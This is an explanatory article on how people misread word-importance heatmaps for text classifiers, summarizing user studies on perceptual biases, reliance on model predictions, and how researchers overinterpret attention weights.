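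Suppose a word's colour and other properties give it a hidden score of 5.0, which corresponds to a rating of 4. If its length adds 0.3, the score becomes 5.3 and the predicted rating is 5, although the colour hasn't changed. If length made no difference, the curve for length would be flat. The model also allows for people who give high ratings throughout, or who respond more strongly to colour than others.

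Colour had by far the largest effect, and readers rated redder words higher over nearly the whole scale. They therefore understood the basic idea, but five other properties also had significant effects on their ratings.

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues think the rise is due to the size of the coloured box, which was twice as wide for an eight-letter word as for a four-letter one. They don't fully explain the fall.

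Research on word clouds, which show a word's importance by its font size, supports the idea that a word's width matters. Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, asked people which of two words had the larger font. When the fonts differed by 5%, people were right 99% of the time if the word in the larger font was also longer, but 87% of the time if it was shorter. Words with the same width but different numbers of letters caused no such bias, so people were apparently responding to width rather than the number of letters.

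Readers also gave the same shade of red lower ratings in longer sentences and in sentences where more of the other words were darker. In the film review, "not" has a score of .286 and ranks second. If "not" had the same score and shade in another review where all the other words were paler, readers would tend to rate it higher. Schuff and colleagues conclude that people judge colours relative to one another and lack a fixed reference point. A longer sentence contains more shades, so readers may hold back the highest ratings in case a darker red appears.

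Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences. People may have rated cautiously at first to leave room for more extreme cases, then adjusted as they learned the range of colours. Ratings were still rising at the end, so a few practice examples would probably not have removed the effect.

Readers gave higher importance ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment than to slightly positive words highlighted in the same shade. This looks like substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one. They consider which words would matter to them instead of working out which words influenced the model.

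### Three errors in the readers' own words

Participants could explain their ratings, and some of their comments describe these errors. One person counted four levels of red in "Absolutely amazing job!" and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest. But a word's rank doesn't determine its place on a seven-point scale, because the third-darkest word could have a score of .90 or .10.

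Other readers treated a very light colour as no colour at all. One rated a punctuation mark 1 because it had "no color code around it at all", and another thought the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname. The scores did not divide words into those the model had used and those it had ignored. This error could be common with attention heatmaps of long texts, where a few words may be dark and hundreds nearly white.

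The third error was to disregard the colour. In "Room was amazing.", the full stop was red, but one participant couldn't see why it would be important and gave it a 3. That could be a serious mistake with a BERT classifier, which can depend on punctuation. Heatmaps are useful partly because they can reveal such surprises.

This comment also reveals a weakness in the study, because the participant had seen the red but did not believe it. The question asked what people thought had mattered to the model, so a low rating could mean that they misread the colour or that they distrusted it. Distrust was reasonable, since the scores were random and often made no sense. The sentiment effect may therefore be partly scepticism. The effect of word length is harder to explain this way, because few people would have a considered opinion that eight-letter words matter more than four-letter ones.

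### Which effects recur

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with a supposed fact-checking model, collecting 3,750 ratings from 25 people. In a third study, they collected 9,000 ratings from 60 new participants, using English reviews and integrated gradients scores from a sentiment classifier. Each participant saw 50 sentences as a plain heatmap and the other 100 in two alternative displays.

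Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used a similar design with 150 English Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. Of their 100 participants, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores from BART, a Transformer with both an encoder and a decoder. The table shows which properties significantly affected ratings of plain heatmaps in the five experiments. A dash means the researchers reported no result.

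| Property | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of presentation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank in the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
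| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Sentiment | yes | – | no | – | – |

Only word length affected ratings every time, though the shape of the curve varied. In German, ratings levelled off after about 15 characters instead of falling after eight, perhaps because German words are longer. Jacovi and colleagues write that capital letters also mattered with SHAP scores, but their statistics don't support this (p = .71).

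An effect missing from one column may still exist. The integrated-gradients study had only 3,000 ratings of plain heatmaps, so it could easily have missed a weak effect. The task readers believe the model is doing also changes which words they consider important. In the German study, numbers and time expressions such as "today" got higher ratings than punctuation of the same shade. Schuff and colleagues suggest that dates and numbers matter more for judging facts than for judging sentiment. Words in capitals also got higher ratings in the German study, by about one point on the seven-point scale.

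The participants were mostly lay readers, and none of the experiments used attention weights. A developer who knows that classifiers can rely on full stops might be less inclined to dismiss a red highlight on one. Expertise may help less with reading the colours accurately. In *Color Sequences for Univariate Maps*, Ware (1988) asked 12 students to read values from a coloured map, and those in surveying engineering did no better than those in computer science. The sample was small, but the result gives no reason to assume that experts avoid misreading colours.

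### How a neighbouring word changes the rating

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a word's colour affects how people judge the word beside it. They distinguished neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word from those that don't. To count as a phrase, the two words had to belong to the same smallest grammatical unit and occur together unusually often in Wikipedia.

The paper's example is a sentence about a company with headquarters "in New York since its IPO". Suppose "York" has a score of .50, a medium red. "New" is its left neighbour and belongs to the same phrase, while "since" is its right neighbour and doesn't. With random scores, the results suggest the following:

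| Change in a neighbour | Effect on the rating of "York" |
|---|---|
| "New" becomes darker than "York" | rises |
| "New" becomes paler than "York" | falls |
| "since" becomes darker than "York" | falls |
| "since" becomes paler than "York" | rises |

Readers' ratings of a word's importance can shift towards the importance of a neighbouring word, which psychologists call assimilation, or away from it, which they call contrast. Readers seem to treat "New York" as one unit, so their rating of "York" shifts towards the importance of "New", but they treat "since" as a separate item, so their rating of "York" shifts away from it. Assimilation occurred only when the rated word had a medium score, between about .25 and .75, so a very dark or very pale "York" would be less affected by "New".

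The influence wasn't equal in both directions. If a reader rated "New" instead, "York" would be a right neighbour in the same phrase, and right neighbours of this kind had no significant effect when the scores were random. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right partly explains the difference.

Left and right neighbours had different effects when the colours showed SHAP scores instead of random ones. A right neighbour in the same phrase significantly affected a word's rating, but a left neighbour did not. In "New York", a dark "York" would raise the rating of a pale "New" but lower the rating of a medium one, while the colour of "New" would not detectably change the rating of "York". Jacovi and colleagues think this may be because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related, while random scores are independent.

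Both experiments showed that neighbours can influence ratings and that belonging to a phrase makes a difference, but they don't support a simple rule for predicting the direction of the influence. Two of the three significant effects with random scores were close to the usual threshold (p = .038 and .049), and all the neighbour effects were much weaker than the effect of the word's own colour.

Some of the contrast may come from colour vision. A grey patch looks darker on a white background than on a black one, and Ware found that this effect causes large errors when people match colours to a key. Ten people judged the colour of a disc surrounded by other colours. Their average error with a grey-to-red scale, similar to the one in these heatmaps, was more than three times their error with a spectrum scale. With a grey scale, they consistently judged the disc to be more different from its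 surroundings than it was.

But the disc was completely surrounded by colour, whereas a word has coloured boxes mainly on its left and right. Colour contrast also can't explain why "New" would pull the rating of "York" towards its own shade, or why it would matter whether two words form a phrase.

### Corrected colours and bar charts

In the integrated-gradients study, Schuff and colleagues tested two alternatives to the plain heatmap. One changed the colours to compensate for the expected errors. The statistical model from the English study predicted how important a word would seem in its own sentence, and how important the same score would seem in a neutral context. If p is the first prediction and p_ref the second, the expected distortion is

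b = p − p_ref

If b is positive, readers will probably overrate the word, so the procedure makes it slightly paler. If b is negative, the procedure makes the word slightly redder. Changing one word can alter the ranks of the others, so the procedure has to go through the sentence repeatedly. In one example, it made "thanks" paler and the less striking words around it redder.

Correcting the colours removed an estimated 95% of the distortion in "Great people!" and 84% in "I remain unhappy." The same statistical model produced both the corrections and these estimates, so the figures aren't evidence that people read the new colours more accurately.

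The other alternative replaced coloured backgrounds with a bar for each word. All the bars had the same width, whatever the word's length, and the top and bottom of the drawing area marked scores of 1 and 0. This gave readers the fixed reference points that a plain heatmap seemed to lack. The table shows which properties still affected ratings.

| Property | Plain heatmap | Corrected colours | Bars |
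|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | no |
| Rank in the sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of presentation | no | no | yes |
| Sentence length | no | yes | no |
| Sentiment | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | no | yes |

Bars removed the effect of word length, which is the strongest result for either remedy and supports the explanation based on the size of the coloured area. The bars didn't remove the effect of rank, as Schuff and colleagues had expected, so people apparently compare words with one another even when the scale has visible ends.

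The case for corrected colours is weaker. Schuff and colleagues count the flat curve for order of presentation as a success, but order had no significant effect on judgements of the plain heatmap in this study either (p = .26). With corrected colours, word length still distorted readers' judgements, though in a different way, and this was the only display where sentence length, sentiment and capital letters affected them. The correction may have been too strong, because it was based on other people's ratings of random scores. It also complicates the legend, because the same shade of red can stand for different scores on different words.

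Corrected colours raised the ratings overall by about 0.7 of a point on the seven-point scale, and bars lowered them by about 0.4. These shifts mean that ratings from different displays aren't directly comparable, but neither shift is an improvement or a fault, because there is no correct rating.

Bars have drawbacks too. Xiong and Ceja (2019), in *Biased Average Position Estimates in Line and Bar Graphs*, found that people also misjudge positions in graphs, and that irrelevant values in the same graph can bias their estimates. Readers also may not like bars, as *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) found with medical documents.

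In Alexander and colleagues' word clouds, coloured boxes with corrected widths removed the bias towards wide words. A text heatmap could similarly put a swatch of fixed size under each word, which would keep the colours without giving longer words a larger coloured area. Schuff and colleagues didn't test this option.

### Merging words into phrases

Jacovi and colleagues question whether heatmaps should still show scores word by word. If readers see "New York" as one unit, a heatmap could give it one colour. A participant in Schuff and colleagues' study had a similar problem with "took care of it", where "it" had its own colour but made little sense outside the phrase.

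Highlighting whole sentences can help readers more than highlighting single words. *More Than Words* (2021) reports an experiment in which people labeled texts with and without highlights. Word highlights lowered their accuracy on both datasets. Sentence highlights raised accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on the other, but on that second dataset they still did better than word highlights on a measure that combined accuracy and speed.

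Phrases may also suit the scores better than single words do. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) describes importance scores leaking between words of the same phrase, probably because removing one word leaves an ungrammatical sentence. On 30 texts, the scores correlated with one annotator's judgements at .31 for single words and .66 for phrases. The annotator was one of the paper's authors, and such agreement is evidence that the scores seem plausible to a reader more than that they faithfully reflect how the classifier works.

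*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared highlighted tokens with explanations that show how spans of text interact. The span-based explanations agreed better with human annotations but had lower comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the highlighted text changed the prediction less. The paper describes this as a trade-off between the two goals. Readers' preferences don't resolve it. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), 56% preferred a display that mixed larger and smaller units and 44% preferred whole sentences, a difference that could be chance.

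Merging also requires a rule for combining scores. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) used grammar to group an average of 24.4 tokens per sentence into 15.3 spans, and counted a span as highlighted if it contained any of the top-scoring tokens. This simple rule can highlight a low-scoring word because of its neighbour, so the display builds in the error readers make when they let one word's score affect how important a neighbouring word seems.

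Adding up the scores of individual words can also mislead. In the film review, removing "not" lowers the probability of "negative" by .80 and removing "good" raises it by .03, so the scores for "not good" add up to a drop of .77. Removing both words at once lowers it by only .35. If a heatmap of deletion scores gives the phrase a single colour, that colour should show the score for removing the whole phrase.

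## How heatmaps affect trust and decisions

Misjudging a heatmap's shades gives readers a wrong idea of which words mattered, but people who use a classifier at work usually have to decide whether to accept its label. A heatmap might help them decide, make no difference, or lead them to accept labels they should have rejected.

### Liking, agreeing and relying

People rely on a model appropriately when they accept its correct predictions and reject its mistakes. They can like a heatmap, or agree with the model more often when they see one, without doing this. Researchers usually measure liking by asking how helpful the heatmap was. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that over-reliance is a behavior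 rather than a feeling or attitude, so a questionnaire about trust can't measure it directly.

Suppose a moderator checks 100 posts that a classifier has labelled "allowed" or "abusive", and 87 of the labels are correct. If the moderator accepts a random 80% of the labels and reverses the rest, about 72 decisions will be right. If seeing heatmaps leads the moderator to accept every label, 87 will be right. Accuracy rises by 15 points, but the moderator now catches none of the classifier's 13 mistakes.

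With two labels, a person's accuracy is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of predictions that are correct, a is the share of correct predictions that the person accepts, and b is the share of incorrect ones that the person accepts. Appropriate reliance means a high a and a low b. When the model is usually right, raising both also raises accuracy, so an experiment that reports only accuracy can't show whether a heatmap helped people spot errors.

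### Real and random highlights

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and the deceptive ones came from people paid to write about a stay they had imagined. A linear classifier, which gives each word one fixed weight, correctly classified 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each condition had 80 Mechanical Turk participants, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice examples.

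The heatmap coloured the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue, with the darkest shade for the largest weight. It did not show the sign of the weights, because showing which words pointed to "deceptive" could have revealed the predicted label. Unlike an attention heatmap, it accurately showed which words had the largest weights in the model.

| Shown with the review | Human accuracy |
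|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without the label, the heatmap improved accuracy only slightly, and shading the words worked no better than highlighting all ten in one colour. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain came from the practice reviews. One of these, a deceptive review, had "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern later.

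Adding the heatmap to the label raised people's accuracy by more than ten points, almost as much as telling them the model's accuracy did. To find out why, Lai and Tan measured what they call trust, the share of predictions that people followed. Trust was 78.7% with the heatmap and 73.4% with a control that highlighted the same number of words at random. Even with the random highlights, trust was significantly higher than with the label alone.

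The random highlights made people agree with the model more, even though they contained no information about it. Participants who saw only the label were 61.9% accurate, which implies that they followed roughly 65% of the predictions. By that estimate, random highlights raised agreement by more than half as much as the real heatmap did. The real heatmap was significantly more persuasive, so its content also had some effect.

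The heatmap did little to help people find mistakes. By the formula, an accuracy of 72.5% and an agreement rate of 78.7% imply that people accepted about 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the incorrect ones. If they had accepted 78.7% of the predictions at random, their accuracy would have been 71.2%, so nearly all of the benefit came from agreeing more often with a model that was usually right.

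People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones in all five conditions that showed a label. The difference was significant only in the condition with the stated accuracy and the one with random highlights, not with the real heatmap.

Stating a model's accuracy is simpler than drawing a heatmap, but people didn't interpret the number well. When Lai and Tan falsely described the model as 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss for two labels, people still followed it more than when they saw no accuracy figure. Adding that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times" reduced agreement by about ten points, to around the level when people saw only the predicted label.

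### Attention highlights from BERT

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used the same reviews to test attention highlights from a fine-tuned BERT. They scored words by the common method of averaging [CLS] attention in the last layer, then highlighted the ten words with the highest scores. They compared the attention highlights with LIME scores for BERT and with the weights of a linear classifier. The 480 participants saw highlights but no predicted label.

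BERT was more accurate than the linear classifier (90.9% compared with 86.3%), but its highlights were less useful. People were most accurate with the linear classifier's highlights, less accurate with LIME's and least accurate with those from BERT's attention. All the differences were significant, and the order was the same whether or not people had first studied a tutorial of ten highlighted examples.

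Attention may have done poorly largely because its weights are unsigned, so they can't show which label a word supports. The other two methods coloured words red for deceptive and green for genuine. In a separate experiment with the linear classifier, where everyone had a tutorial, unsigned highlights were no better than none (p = .67), while signed ones raised accuracy from about 60% to 70%. But signed colours also give readers a clue to the prediction. In one deceptive review, seven of the ten highlighted words were red, so a reader could have guessed the label by counting colours.

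The tutorials also showed that people can like an explanation without learning much from it. The most popular tutorial combined written guidelines with highlighted examples, and about 90% of its users called it useful. When they then judged reviews without help, they were not significantly more accurate than people given no tutorial (p = .10).

In interviews with 16 students, all 12 who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why the words were highlighted, and they made up their own reasons. One highlighted word was "Chicago", a sign of a deceptive review. Lai and colleagues explain that people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it, but a reader can't learn that from a red box around the word.

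*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether highlights teach people how a classifier behaves. Participants guessed how the classifier would label hotel reviews, then edited each review to make the classifier less confident without changing the experience described. They saw highlights during training but not during the test.

In the test, neither LIME nor integrated gradients clearly helped people guess a BERT classifier's label or lower its confidence. People did pay attention to the highlights, since more than 40% of their edits were to highlighted text. Seeing word weights from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT did help people lower BERT's confidence. This may be because a linear model gives a word the same weight in every review, so what people learn from one review applies to the next. A BERT heatmap explains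 only one prediction, and the same word may have a different effect in another review.

### When the highlighted words look unfair

A heatmap can also change decisions by making the classifier seem fair or unfair. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 600 people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. They trained two linear classifiers that gave the same predictions for all 14 biographies in the study. One used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance". One group saw LIME highlights for the first classifier, another for the second, and a third saw only the predictions.

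Eight of the 14 predictions were correct. The six mistakes all followed a stereotype, labelling women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors. Neither set of highlights changed people's overall accuracy or made them better at telling mistakes from correct predictions.

The highlights changed which predictions people rejected. People who saw gendered words highlighted more often overrode predictions that matched the stereotype, whether or not those predictions were correct. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that the overall override rate was 4.5 percentage points higher with gendered highlights than with job-related ones. People who saw job-related words highlighted were more likely to accept stereotyped predictions, including wrong ones. As a result, the gap in error rates between men and women narrowed with gendered highlights and widened with job-related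 ones.

The job-related highlights were falsely reassuring, because the classifier behind them made exactly the same stereotyped mistakes as the one behind the gendered highlights. The gendered highlights led to a fairer result, but only because the classifier's mistakes in this study followed the stereotype that people were correcting for. Indiscriminate overriding also did little harm to accuracy, because the model was wrong so often. Randomly overriding another 4.5% of predictions would lower accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points with this selection of biographies, but by 3.3 points with a classifier that is right 87% of the time.

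Highlights don't always increase over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect on how often people made errors when the AI's suggestion was wrong (p = .48). Adding written reasoning made such errors significantly more common (p = .004). Online participants over-relied more than tutors did, so experiments with crowdworkers may overstate over-reliance among people who know the task.

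### Five medical experts who were not persuaded

Experts can also find attention heatmaps unhelpful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo and colleagues built an interface for sorting medical research by study type, such as randomised trials and systematic reviews. Five medical experts each labelled 200 articles. The classifier was XLNet, which had an average F1 of .97 on a large test set. Its word scores came from the last layer's attention, averaged over heads.

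The experts saw the scores as background colour, as the darkness of the letters or as bars under the words. Another condition showed plain text. After each article, they rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words and of the model's predicted probability from 1 to 5. Ratings for the probability averaged above 4 for every type of article, while those for the highlighted words were much lower. For systematic reviews, the highlighted words averaged 2.58 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. For broad syntheses, which summarise several reviews, they averaged 2.32 and 1.57.

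The experts also completed a standard workload questionnaire. Higher scores mean a greater burden, except on the performance scale, where they mean people felt more successful.

| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
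| Letter darkness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Background colour had the lowest scores for demand and effort, but the experts felt most successful and least frustrated with plain text. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that this is because the experts were used to plain text. Bars scored poorly on helpfulness and frustration, although they had removed the effect of word length in Schuff and colleagues' experiment. People may therefore not want to use the display they read most accurately.

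The workload differences are weak evidence because the study had only five participants. Many of the standard deviations were above 20 points, so one or two people could have produced most of the gaps. The helpfulness ratings have a similar weakness, because 200 ratings from one expert are not independent of each other. The choice of model and task may also have affected the results. When a classifier is this accurate, an expert may need only its predicted probability.

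The study is still useful evidence that heatmaps don't always persuade people. These experts saw highlights beside the predictions of a very accurate model and were unimpressed, perhaps rightly, since last-layer attention is a poor guide to what drives a prediction. But the study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the heatmaps changed the experts' decisions. People can follow a model more often because of highlights they consider unhelpful.

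### The wider pattern for images

Researchers have run many more such experiments with images. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which are heatmaps laid over a picture to show the areas that influenced a classifier. Of the 47 studies that compared people's performance with and without the maps, about 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study could report different results for different conditions.

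The maps were most reliably useful for finding faults in a model, such as relying on something irrelevant in the picture. They were less useful when people had to classify the image themselves. In those tasks, they helped mostly when the model was right, and in several studies they made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. In one medical study, they led experts to see disease in normal images.

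Müller warns against reading too much into the percentages because they count results without measuring their size. Only 53% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. The review also excluded text, and Labarta and colleagues' palette study, in which confidence far exceeded accuracy, used images too. A highlighted word is more specific than a highlighted patch of a picture, which might contain several features. But both show only where the model's evidence supposedly was, not how the model used it, so the same problems could easily arise with text.

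### How researchers overread heatmaps

People who build and study classifiers make similar mistakes. Müller describes interviews in which AI developers found an apparent problem in a few saliency maps and then stopped looking for others. This left them unsure whether the problem affected the whole dataset.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) notes that attention heatmaps can be particularly persuasive when authors, perhaps unintentionally, pick examples that fit a story. Suppose the darkest word looks sensible in only 30% of a classifier's heatmaps. Three heatmaps chosen at random would all look sensible less than 3% of the time, but an author with 100 to choose from could easily find three that do. Choosing examples at random, or showing failures next to successes, would give readers a fairer impression.

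Arora and colleagues complain that researchers evaluate many explanation methods only by inspecting a few examples in which the highlights match their intuitions. Neely and colleagues, however, recommend having people check whether explanations match human intuition for a particular use, which would test an explanation's plausibility but not its faithfulness.

Some researchers have also treated attention to a word as evidence that a classifier uses it. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a recurrent network with attention to predict occupations from online biographies, which Schoeffer and colleagues later used too. They trained one version on the full texts and another on texts without first names or words such as "she" and "his". The second version gave more attention to "women" in every occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as a sign that it was using "women"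 as a substitute for the deleted words.

That may be true, but the attention weights are weak evidence for it. If the weights in each text sum to 1, deleting some words leaves more weight for the rest. For example, if the deleted words had a total weight of .20 and "women" had .04, the weight on "women" would rise to .05 even if the network treated the word as before. This could explain a small increase, though probably not a large one.

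De-Arteaga and colleagues also found attention to the word "women" in occupations where the classifier was about equally accurate for women and men. They concluded that using gender information doesn't necessarily produce a gap in accuracy. But softmax gives every word some weight, so a weight above zero doesn't show that the classifier used the word.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had a better test for the deleted words, which directly measured how changing them affected the output. When they removed first names and swapped words such as "she" and "he", the network trained on the full texts changed its predicted occupation for 4.6% of the biographies. Replacing "women" in the same way would have shown whether the second network depended on that word.

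A classifier can be biased even if its heatmaps show little attention on gendered words. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2019) found that a biased classifier's attention highlights can mislead people about its bias.
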